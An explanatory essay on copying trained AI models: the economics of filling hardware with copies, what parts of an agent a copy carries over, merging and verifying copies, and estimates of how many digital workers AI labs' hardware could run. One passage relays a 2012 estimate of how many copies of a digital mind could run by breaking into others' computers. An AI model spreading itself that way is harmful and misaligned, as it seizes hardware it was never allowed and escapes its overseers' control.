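# Copying digital minds: filling hardware with trained software and spreading one improvement to every copy

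## The argument that one improved AI can replace all the others

A trained AI system is a program plus a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and the copy has the skills of the original. In their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if one AI becomes 10 percent better than the others at earning money per dollar of "rentable hardware", copies of it can replace all the others on the same machines, each 10 percent more efficient than the AI it replaces. Educating a person improves only that person's performance.

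The passage is a few lines long, in a chapter mostly about when machines might outdo people at mental work and what would follow. It contains four claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

- Software keeps its acquired skills when someone copies it. A new copy of a system that can do bookkeeping does not have to learn bookkeeping.
- The number of copies can grow until they fill the available hardware, so the supply of computers sets the size of the workforce.
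- Once a better version exists, its owner can shut down the older copies and start the better one on the machines they leave free.
- Human education works on one person at a time.

Being able to copy an improved AI is not enough reason to replace all the others with it. The improved version might need twice the hardware, or it might be better at invoices but worse at payroll, in which case a sensible owner would keep both. The argument uses education only as a contrast, so its three claims about software would still hold if schools became ten times faster. The contrast is also narrower than it may seem, because people pass on what they learn by writing manuals, and firms spread better procedures. One example, from a footnote in the chapter, is the pharmacy chain CVS, which copied an improved ordering system to its stores. But nobody can copy a skill directly from one person's brain into a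 thousand others within hours.

### The basic terms

A company might use an AI model to do bookkeeping for small shops. The shopkeepers photograph their invoices, and the model reads them and enters the amounts in the accounts. Before any shop can use the model, a developer has to train it. In *training*, the developer runs a large amount of text and examples through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called *weights*, until the output is right. The weights hold the model's general knowledge and skills. A developer trains each version once. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress, describes training as often the most computationally demanding part of building a model. *Inference* is running the finished weights to do a job, such as entering a bakery's invoices.

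If forty shops send in invoices at the same time, the company runs forty copies. A *copy* is one running instance of the model, with its own task and working memory. All forty have identical weights, but the copy working for the bakery has the bakery's invoices in its working memory and cannot access the florist's. A *fleet* is all the copies that one owner runs.

Copies read and write in *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. USCC gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may process as three pieces. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word letter is roughly 400 tokens. AI companies often charge by the token, so this kind of labour is priced somewhat like piecework.

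Older writing on the subject uses the term *digital minds* more often than "models". *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) defines a digital mind as a mind that runs on a computer. This includes both artificial intelligence built from scratch and "uploads", hypothetical software emulations of particular human brains. Here the term means any software system that does mental work.

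### Earnings per hardware dollar

The 2012 claim is about *earnings per hardware dollar*, which is what a copy earns in a period divided by the rent of its hardware for that period.

Suppose the bookkeeping company runs 1,000 copies, each earning 3.00 dollars an hour on hardware that rents for 2.00 dollars an hour. Each copy earns 3.00 / 2.00 = 1.50 dollars per dollar spent on hardware. The developer then produces a version that is 10 percent better, and the company installs it everywhere. Each copy now earns 3.30 dollars an hour, which raises the ratio to 1.65, and the fleet's earnings rise by 300 dollars an hour, from 3,000 to 3,300. Training one person who does the same work for 3.00 dollars an hour to the same higher standard would add 0.30 dollars an hour.

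The thousandfold difference between those gains comes from the size of the fleet, not from how clever the software is. The difference shrinks if the human starts from a higher wage. A bookkeeper who earns 30 dollars an hour and improves by 10 percent adds 3 dollars, which reduces the fleet's advantage to a hundred to one.

Because improvement is measured per dollar, making the software faster or cheaper to run counts just as much as making it more skilful. The developer could reach the same 1.65 without making any copy better at its job, by cutting the hardware each copy needs to about 1.82 dollars' worth an hour. The company could then run 1,100 copies for its old rent of 2,000 dollars an hour and also bring in 3,300, provided that another hundred shops want their books done.

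The 2.00 dollar rent is a round number, below current prices. In mid-October 2026, the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, rented for 2.74 dollars an hour on completed deals, and the median advertised price was 3.53 dollars, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If each copy in the example occupied one such chip (in practice one chip can serve several copies), the same 10 percent would affect what the company keeps very differently at each of these rents.

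| Rent per copy, dollars an hour | Earnings per hardware dollar, before and after | Left after rent, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.50, then 1.65 | 1.00, then 1.30 |
| 2.74 | 1.09, then 1.20 | 0.26, then 0.56 |
| 3.53 | 0.85, then 0.93 | −0.53, then −0.23 |

At the middle rent, a 10 percent improvement more than doubles the surplus. At the highest rent, the company loses money on every copy with or without the improvement, and should not be running the fleet at all. The same improvement can therefore raise profit modestly, double it or be of no use, depending on the rent, which the AI's developer does not control.

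Chip rents are now easy to look up, because S&P Global Energy launched daily assessments of US rents in late 2026, quoted per chip-hour and per million output tokens. Some managers already guide decisions with a measure close to the ratio. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen writes that Musk reportedly told engineers to put revenue per chip ahead of benchmark scores.

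### Other versions of the idea

Sotala's survey came out in the same year as the chapter and covers copying in more detail. Sotala compared the cost of a new human worker with the cost of a new copy. A child takes nine months to gestate and then two or even three decades to become productive, depending on the work. Raising one in the United States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years, at the prices of the time. Once the first digital mind has been built and paid for, copying it takes very little time and costs only access to the hardware.

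Hardware limits the number of digital minds, much as food and medicine limit a human population. Sotala estimated this limit for a digital mind that spreads by breaking into other people's computers. One study had found that networks of hijacked machines could reach 350,000 members. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, was getting about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second from 290,000 machines. If personal computers became a hundred times faster, a hijacked network of 350,000 machines would supply about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Assuming one mind needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, that network could run about 12,000 copies.

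The weakness of this calculation is its divisor, the computing power needed to run one mind. The estimates that Sotala collected ranged from 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second to 10<sup>25</sup>, the top of the range for a detailed brain emulation. The network could run over a million copies at the low figure but not even one at the high figure. The method is sound enough, but in 2012 nobody had a working system from which to measure its most important input.

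Sotala also separated copying from the other advantages a digital mind might have. Most of these, such as redesigning one's own reasoning or passing a single skill to another mind as a self-contained module, depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. But an owner can copy a whole mind without understanding how it works, which is useful because the weights of a modern model are very hard to interpret. Finding the 10 percent improvement in the first place could require more understanding, but Sotala described a method that needs little: make thousands of copies, modify each one differently, test them all for a long time, and delete those that are no better.

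In *Digital people would be an even bigger deal*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument, starting from brain emulation. Karnofsky imagined a computer simulation of a specific person, living in a virtual environment and reacting to everything as that person would. Such "digital people" do not exist, and Karnofsky wrote that nobody yet knows how to make one. The final section describes how, if they did exist, one of them could make hundreds of copies of itself to try different ways of learning a skill, keep the most successful, and make many copies of that one. This adds a contest among the copies before the replacement step in the 2012 argument.

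In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) later applied the idea to companies, asking what Google could do with a million AI engineers as good as its best, with the same judgment and unwritten know-how. Patel gave the overall picture only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right, but his point about training costs strengthens the 2012 argument. An owner can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, and so can afford to train far more deeply than would make sense for a single worker. In the bookkeeping example, the copies would earn back a million dollars spent on the 10 percent improvement in about 3,300 hours, or less than five months of running around the clock. A single human trainee, gaining 0.30 dollars an hour, would need about 380 years of nonstop work.

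Most criticism of the 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion* addressed points other than copying. The economist Robin Hanson's short 2012 reply, published in the same anthology, disputes how Muehlhauser and Salamon framed the danger. Hanson argued that their worry was an old one, since faster change makes generations differ more in their powers and values, and the older generation dislikes what the younger one does with its power, whether the descendants are machines or "biological meat". He was also wary of the remedy, because building only AI with approved values would require a great concentration of power. His reply does not address the claim about copying, which is unsurprising because he had been working on the economics of copied workers since 1994.

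### Why consciousness does not enter into it

The ratio is earnings divided by rent. A copy earns the same fee whether or not it is conscious, so the result doesn't depend on one's view of machine consciousness. Karnofsky assumed that digital people would be conscious, but in the companion *Digital People FAQ* he considered the case where they are not and judged that the section on productivity would be "pretty unchanged". Other authors use the vocabulary for questions separate from how much work AI systems do. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* counts systems with traits such as agency and personality, because those traits make them natural candidates for moral consideration.

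Consciousness could still matter indirectly, through the law. In one scenario in the FAQ, regulators treat digital people as persons with full rights, and each one starts out with a prepaid contract that keeps it running for decades. An owner could not shut down such a fleet just because a system 10 percent better had become available. In their replacement step, Muehlhauser and Salamon assume that the owner may switch copies off at will, as owners of today's AI models can.

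### What a forecaster has to estimate

The 300 dollars in the worked example came from a multiplication:

added earnings per hour = number of copies × earnings per copy × size of the improvement × share of the fleet replaced

or 1,000 × 3.00 × 0.10 × 1. Every one of those inputs was an assumption. To turn the argument into a forecast, someone has to find real values for them, and for a few things that the multiplication leaves out:

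1. How much of a system's skill and memory a copy carries over. If part of the improvement lies outside the weights, in one copy's working memory for instance, then copying the weights alone will not spread it.
2. How many copies a given stock of hardware can run.
3. How much work those copies get done together, which may be a good deal less than one copy's output times their number.
4. How long it takes to test an improved version and put it in place of the rest, what that costs, and how many of the old copies stay where they are because the new version is worse at their particular job.
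5. How much of the gain the owner keeps once rivals have caught up, customers have bargained the price down and hardware rents have moved.
6. What it would cost to get the same gain by educating people. The 0.30 dollars an hour is only one side of that comparison, since both the course and the training run have a price.
7. How far the improved copies, if their owner sets them to work on AI research, shorten the wait for the next 10 percent.

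## What a copy of an AI system carries over

Suppose one copy of the bookkeeping model has worked on the bakery's accounts since spring. If the company copies the weights, the second system can read any invoice, but it has no record that the bakery's flour supplier bills twice a month, and it cannot log in to the bakery's ledger. The first copy is part of an *agent*, which is a model plus the software that lets it use tools and work through multi-step tasks. An agent's abilities are spread across several parts, and some are easier to copy than others.

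### The parts of a working agent

| Part | In the bookkeeping example | How the owner copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General skill at reading invoices and doing accounts | Copy one very large set of files |
| Adapter | A small correction trained on the company's past invoices | Copy a small file and attach it to the same base model |
| Context | The text of the current job: instructions, invoices, the model's reasoning so far | Copy the text |
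| Cache | Intermediate results the model has computed from that text | Copy several gigabytes, or recompute them |
| Memory and skill files | A note on the flour supplier; a procedure for credit notes | Copy the text |
| Tools | The program that posts entries to the ledger | Install the same program |
| Access rights | The login for the bakery's bank | Ask the bank and the bakery |

An adapter specialises a model by training a small set of new weights without retraining the original ones. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, or 25 million numbers, the developer trains two thin grids, 5,000 by 32 and 32 by 5,000, and the software adds their product to the original. The thin grids hold 320,000 numbers, 1.3 percent as many as the original. This technique, called LoRA, is still in use. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes an adapter of width 32 that fits a 27-billion-parameter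 Qwen model to coding and tool use. An adapter corrects one particular set of weights, so it is of little use without them, and a company that moves to a better base model usually has to train a new one.

Without the cache, a model would have to reprocess its whole context before writing each new token. The cache is far larger than the text. In tests of a system that saves caches to disk, *Working Around the Compute Ceiling* (2026) reports about 17 GB for a text of 96,726 tokens with the open model Gemma 4 31B, while the text alone would fit in roughly 0.4 MB. The same model and text took 39 GB under a different serving program, so an owner cannot count on moving a cache from one program to another. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 27-billion-parameter model that needs only 64 KiB per token, a bit over a third of what Gemma used in the first test. Its full context of 262,144 tokens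 would take 16 GiB.

An owner can throw the cache away and rebuild it from the text, but this takes time. In the same tests, with a prompt of about 5,200 tokens, loading a saved cache was faster than recomputing it on all seven types of chip. An improved version of the model cannot use its predecessor's cache, because that cache was computed with the old weights, so the new version has to process the text again.

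Memory files and skill files are text that an agent reads when it needs them. A memory file records facts, and a skill file records a procedure, sometimes with a short program attached. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, reads a file of project notes at the start of each session. These files are tiny compared with the weights, but they hold much of what an agent learns while working. A different model can read them too.

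### Making a copy, step by step

In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) timed the stages of starting a new copy. The serving software first starts its processes, loads its program libraries and sets up communication between the GPUs, the chips that do the calculating. Then it builds the empty structure of the model, reads the weights from disk into main memory and copies them to the GPUs. Last, it reserves room for the cache and compiles the operations it will repeat. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, and a Qwen model of 30 billion parameters, these three stages took 26, 58 and 23 seconds.

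A much larger model makes a better test of the 2012 argument. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights take 4 bits each, or half a byte, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. If K3.1 Pro uses the same format:

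size = parameters × bytes per parameter = 2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

K3's real files are a little bigger, at 1.54 terabytes according to a user discussion on Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot publishes its weights. Most of the difference comes from the number format, which adds one shared 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. That brings the size to 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from a few parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision.

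Loading time is then size divided by read speed. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that loading time in vLLM rises almost perfectly linearly with model size, so scaling up from smaller models is reasonable. The speeds below come from three set-ups. The first two come from a modest server in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026). Yuan and colleagues had networked storage rated at 50 GB/s, and their improved loader used nearly 80 percent of that. The fastest figure is for traffic between machines in a training cluster, from *FlashNext-RL* (2026).

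| Where the weights come from | GB per second | Time for 1,540 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One solid-state drive | 4.9 | 5 min 14 s |
| The machine's main memory | 25.3 | 61 s |
| Fast networked storage | 40 | 39 s |
| Another machine in the cluster | 390 | 4 s |

These are best cases, and ordinary software is much slower. Starting a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain vLLM took Yuan and colleagues 236 seconds, including 162 seconds of loading. At two bytes per parameter, that model is 470 GB, so the weights loaded at 2.9 GB/s. This was about 6 percent of what the storage could deliver, because the software fetched the weights one small, irregular piece at a time. At that speed, K3.1 Pro would take about 530 seconds to load. If the other stages again took 74 seconds, the copy would be ready in ten minutes, or in about two with the improved loader.

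Further copies on the same machine start faster than the first because the weights are already in main memory. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the first start of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took roughly eighteen times as long as a repeat start.

None of these times depends on how long the original took to train. A model that needed twice as much training but has the same number of weights takes the same time to copy.

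### Duplicating a copy in the middle of a task

A fresh copy starts with an empty context. Sotala described a use for fresh starts with uploads, in which an employer copies a worker while it is rested and motivated, deletes it when it tires, and starts again from the snapshot. Owners of language models already have such a snapshot, since the weights do not change while a copy works. But a fresh copy lacks everything its predecessor had worked out about the job.

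To keep that, the owner can duplicate the running agent. The serving software pauses it between two tokens, copies the context and preferably the cache, and starts a second copy from the same point. The hard part, moving the cache between machines, is already routine because many services read the user's request on one group of machines and write the answer on another. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search company Perplexity AI sends the cache layer by layer in production. If the first machine also keeps working from its own cache, there are two copies of the agent.

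To continue a conversation, a duplicate needs the whole record, including reasoning that never appeared in an answer. In an example from Kimi K3's model card, a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and answers with the first three. The user then asks for the other two it had in mind. A duplicate that has the reasoning can answer 215 and 222, while one with only the visible conversation would have to make something up. Moonshot AI therefore tells developers to pass back the model's complete messages, including all reasoning and tool calls, at every turn.

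Copying an agent does not copy the world it acts on. If the original was about to pay a supplier, both duplicates are about to pay that same supplier. They will also write to the same files unless the owner duplicates the working folder. If the agent was processing a bakery's invoices, a sensible owner would split the job at the moment of copying, giving one duplicate the invoices for January to June and the other the rest. Both would start with everything the original had worked out about the bakery's odd way of numbering credit notes, but by evening each would have learned things the other had not.

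### Merging what separate copies have learned

Merging two such copies is much harder than splitting them. For uploads, Sotala's survey mentions "mind coalescence", the merging of previously separate minds. For today's models, the difficulty depends on where each copy stores what it has learned.

If the copies have only written notes, merging them means editing those notes together. A thousand copies that each write a 1,000-token note produce a million tokens, which about fills the context window of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A person or another copy has to shorten the notes and settle the contradictions. Saved caches can extend the limit. *Working Around the Compute Ceiling* reports that a model that loaded its saved reading block by block answered 24 of 25 test questions over collections of 1 million to 50 million tokens, and the one miss was due to an error in the test program. That is an impressive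 result for looking things up, but weighing a thousand notes against each other is harder.

When the learning has gone into the weights, the obvious idea is to average the copies, weight by weight. A network with two units is enough to show how this can fail. Let its output be

f(x) = max(0, ux) + max(0, vx)

Copy A has u = 1 and v = −1, and copy B has u = −1 and v = 1. Both compute the absolute value of x exactly. Averaging them gives u = 0 and v = 0, so the output is zero for every input. The values cancel because the two units have swapped roles between the copies.

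Training does not fix which unit does which job, so two networks trained from scratch will hardly ever line up. Copies that start from the same trained weights and move only a little way apart mostly keep the same layout, and for them averaging has a chance. But they can still interfere. If training on invoices raised a weight by 0.4 and training on payroll lowered it by 0.4, the average is the old weight and both lessons are gone. Averaging ten copies also shrinks whatever only one of them learned to a tenth of its size. A method called task arithmetic deals with the shrinkage by adding up the changes:

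merged weights = original weights + λ × sum of (each copy's weights − original weights)

where the developer picks λ by trial. The cancelling remains.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested six methods of merging models at a realistic scale in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*. They merged fine-tuned versions of four open-weight models, with twelve versions of each, and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the only one that reliably produced gains. The more elaborate methods, some of them designed to reduce interference between the merged versions, typically made the models significantly worse.

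An owner could avoid merging by having a single copy learn everything in turn, which researchers call continual learning, but a model trained this way tends to forget what it learned earlier. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model new facts and then tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary retraining of all the weights, and by 71 percent after training with a LoRA adapter. Their own method, which changes only the memory slots that a new fact uses unusually heavily, taught the model just as much, and the score fell by only 11 percent. The method needs a model with special memory layers, so it can't be quickly applied to the models companies already run.

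Developers mostly pool the copies' experience instead and train one set of weights on it. *FlashNext-RL* describes a small example. Copies on six inference engines attempt tasks, and one trainer learns from all the attempts. After every step, the trainer sends about 260 GB of new weights to all six, overwriting the old ones, so the copies have no time to diverge. The network transfer alone would take about 0.7 seconds per machine, but gathering, converting and loading the weights brought the average update time to 18.6 seconds.

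Moonshot pooled the training for K3.1 Pro too, across hundreds of subject areas at once. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in every area, and a rise from 55.95 to 61.2 percent over K3 on the company's own test of long coding jobs. Specialised copies can also act as teachers. In one form of distillation, a single student model writes its own answers and several specialist models correct them token by token. This moves the specialists' skills into one model without averaging weights, and rivals can use distillation as well. The developers of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open model of about a trillion parameters, used a method of this kind, according to Hugging Face's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*.

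All of this takes a separate training run, which needs its own data and costs money. It also takes transcripts of the work, and the bakery may not want anyone to train on its invoices. So most deployed products keep the weights fixed between releases and let copies write to text files. This matters for the 2012 argument, which assumes that one AI's improvement is available to all the others. If a copy discovers a better way to handle credit notes and writes it down, the other copies can have it within minutes. But an improvement that nobody can put into words has to wait for the next round of training.

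### What stays behind

The owner can copy the bakery's bank login as easily as any other text, but the bank decides whether a second system may use it. The right to run the model can also have limits. According to Metro Libre, Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year has to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

A new copy carries over only part of a client relationship. It can read every message the client ever sent, but the client may trust only the old arrangement or a particular person at the company. Physical work also requires a body for each copy. A factory that duplicates a robot's control software still has to buy a second robot, and someone has to recalibrate it if its joints are worn differently from the first robot's.

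A model lacks knowledge of a particular site unless someone has trained or briefed it on that site. The screen maker BOE runs a quality-control system that finds tiny defects on its production lines and plans the repairs. According to People's Daily, BOE started from Chinese open models and had to add its own manufacturing expertise and production-line data. A competitor that downloaded the same open models would still lack that data.

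A copy may not run as efficiently as the original. Moonshot reports that when it runs K3 for coding, over 90 percent of cache lookups find results saved from earlier computation. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* warns that a new deployment starts with different traffic and cache behaviour. So two copies with identical weights can earn quite different amounts per dollar of hardware.

Muehlhauser and Salamon noted a more fundamental exception in a footnote. If an AI ran partly on a quantum computer, its owner might be unable to copy its state because of the no-cloning theorem. To prove the theorem, suppose a machine could copy any quantum state, so that it turned |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so the machine would turn the superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩. But two copies of that superposition would be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩),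 which also contains the terms ab|0⟩|1⟩ and ab|1⟩|0⟩. The two results agree only if a or b is zero, so no such machine can exist.

This does not affect present systems, because their weights, contexts and caches are ordinary bits, which a computer can read repeatedly without disturbing them. Even an AI that used a quantum computer as a tool would keep its weights in ordinary memory. It could lose the state of an unfinished quantum calculation, but anyone with the instructions could run the calculation again.

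### Checking that the copy performs like the original

The owner can easily check the copied file by computing a checksum, a short value calculated from all the bits in a file, for both the original and the copy. If the checksums match, the weights are almost certainly identical, though the copy may still perform badly.

Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 performed differently depending on which service ran it. On the company's own service, it made 1,286 tool calls in one test with no formatting errors. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer ran the published weights on vLLM, expecting similar results, and got results so poor that the developer called them broken. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company looked into complaints like this and found large differences between its own service and other companies' versions. Many came from wrong settings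 for how randomly the model picks its next token. Moonshot's tests also look for another cause, bugs in handling the cache.

Some hosts also store the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called *quantization*. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* is a version of K3 at about 2.5 bits a weight, which would reduce its size from 1.4 terabytes to around 0.9. Because the weights are rounded, the copy's checksum would not match the original's. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that even knowing which quantization a host uses is not enough to predict how well its version will perform.

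Two copies with the same weights, software and settings can give different answers. Usually this is deliberate, since models pick each token partly at random. But answers can differ even with the randomness switched off, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps four digits gets 1,000 from (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 and 1,001 from 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4). A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of addition. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one is picked, and everything after it may differ.

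In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to the same model 1,000 times with the randomness off. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After they rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the order of operations, all 1,000 responses were identical.

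Most services do not run that way, so an owner has to compare scores over many answers. One of Moonshot's tests uses the 30 competition mathematics problems of the 2025 AIME and runs each one 32 times, which gives 960 answers. The official service gets 98.4 percent right. Suppose a faulty copy's true rate is 96 percent. On one pass through the 30 problems, both would typically get 29 or 30 right, and nobody could tell them apart. Over 960 answers, the official service would be expected to get 945 right and the copy 922. Chance alone would typically account for a gap of about 7, and this gap is 23.

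Moonshot needed about 15 hours to run all six tests on two servers with eight chips each, while starting a copy of K3.1 Pro with ordinary software might take ten minutes. The owner has to repeat the tests only for each new combination of weights, serving software, settings and type of chip, not for every copy.

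## Counting the copies that a stock of hardware can run

Starting another copy takes minutes, so an owner who wants a bigger fleet runs out of hardware long before running out of time. The bookkeeping company can count its own copies. A forecaster looking in from outside has to divide:

number of workers = computing power available for inference ÷ computing power that one worker's output needs

Computing power here means arithmetic operations (additions or multiplications) per day. The result is given in human-equivalent workers rather than copies, because copies differ in speed and can work around the clock. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces 4.3 million tokens a day. That copy counts as 4.3 workers if a person's daily work takes the model 1 million tokens, but only about half a worker if it takes 8 million.

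### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had hardware equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Around 44 percent of that, or 480,000, went to inference, and the rest went to training and experiments.

An H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations a second, so 480,000 of them at full speed would do about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. Real chips run far below their peak when running language models. Epoch AI assumed that they reach 5 to 30 percent of it and estimated a total of around 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day, which is about 12 percent of the peak.

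To write one token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. OpenAI has not published how many GPT-5, its main model at the time, uses per token, but Epoch AI guessed 50 to 300 billion, which would mean 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At that rate, 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day would produce 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

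Usage data gave a second estimate of the same quantity. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and other companies' software might add 25% more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, accounting for their uncertainties, and got a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder step is converting tokens into workers, and here Epoch AI tried two conversions that disagree badly.

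People think at roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens, over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 79 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The other conversion is based on finished work. METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, gives models software tasks that it has also timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day would need 0.8 to 8 million tokens. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. This conversion is better grounded for programming, but it may be far off for other work. Epoch AI notes, for example, that GPT-5 translates text with many fewer tokens than an estimate based on a person's thinking time.

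Combining the conversions gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range.

The count applies only to tasks that the AI can do. OpenAI could not have taken over the jobs of 7 million people in 2025, because most jobs include something that GPT-5 could not do with any number of tokens. Newer models still face this restriction. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

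### Dividing by the computing power of a brain

Instead of counting tokens, an older method divides the hardware's computing power by that of a human brain. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. That is 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so OpenAI's 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day would support the equivalent of about 116,000 human brains.

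Epoch AI rounds the 116,000 figure to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. The 500 looks like a mistake, because 7 million divided by 116,000 is about 60.

Even a factor of 60 overstates the disagreement, because the brain calculation is for minds that run 24 hours a day, while Epoch AI's estimate is for workers who do eight-hour days. If 116,000 simulated brains work 24 hours a day, they complete 347,000 eight-hour working days every day, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 20.

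Like Sotala's 2012 calculation, the brain method divides by a number that nobody has measured. It also assumes that an AI needs about as much computing as a brain for the same job, and there is no particular reason why it should. A forecaster may have nothing better for a system that does not exist yet, but counting tokens is more informative for a model that people already use.

### The same sum with newer figures

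OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the group converted these figures into chip counts, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling each year. The group estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. Both figures probably exclude the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might raise the total by up to a quarter.

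About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for OpenAI at the end of 2026, which would mean roughly four times as much computing power as a year earlier. Spending trends suggest similar growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling each year, and a dollar has historically bought about 30 percent more computing each year, so OpenAI's computing would grow by a factor of 3.9 per year.

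The table repeats the October 2025 calculation with these inputs. Two of its numbers are derived from Epoch AI's medians. Dividing 10<sup>25</sup> operations by 19 trillion tokens gives about 530 billion operations per token, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by 7 million workers gives about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day.

| | October 2025 estimate | End of 2025 | End of 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
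| OpenAI's hardware, H100 equivalents | 1.1 million | 1.74 million | 7 million |
| Share used for inference | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Hardware for inference | 480,000 | 870,000 | 3.5 million |
| Share of peak speed reached | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Operations a day | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Tokens a day, at 530 billion operations each | 19 trillion | 34 trillion | 135 trillion |
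| Workers, at 2.7 million tokens a day | 7 million | 12.5 million | 50 million |

If OpenAI had stopped all research and training at the end of 2025 and used every chip for inference, the figure in the middle column would have been 25 million.

Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at that point. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 computing costs at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. If the chips were split in the same proportion as the spending, about 470,000 were running models for customers, enough for just under 7 million workers on the same assumptions.

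The last column needs the most caution because it holds the model fixed at something like GPT-5 from 2025. OpenAI now runs newer models that can do more kinds of work and may use more or fewer operations per task. The hardware could run roughly 50 million GPT-5 workers, but the number of GPT-6.2 workers could be quite different.

### Memory and idle capacity

The estimates so far are based only on how much arithmetic the chips can do. When a model generates text, reading from memory is usually the tighter limit, because for every new token the chips have to fetch the weights again, along with the cache of each copy they are serving.

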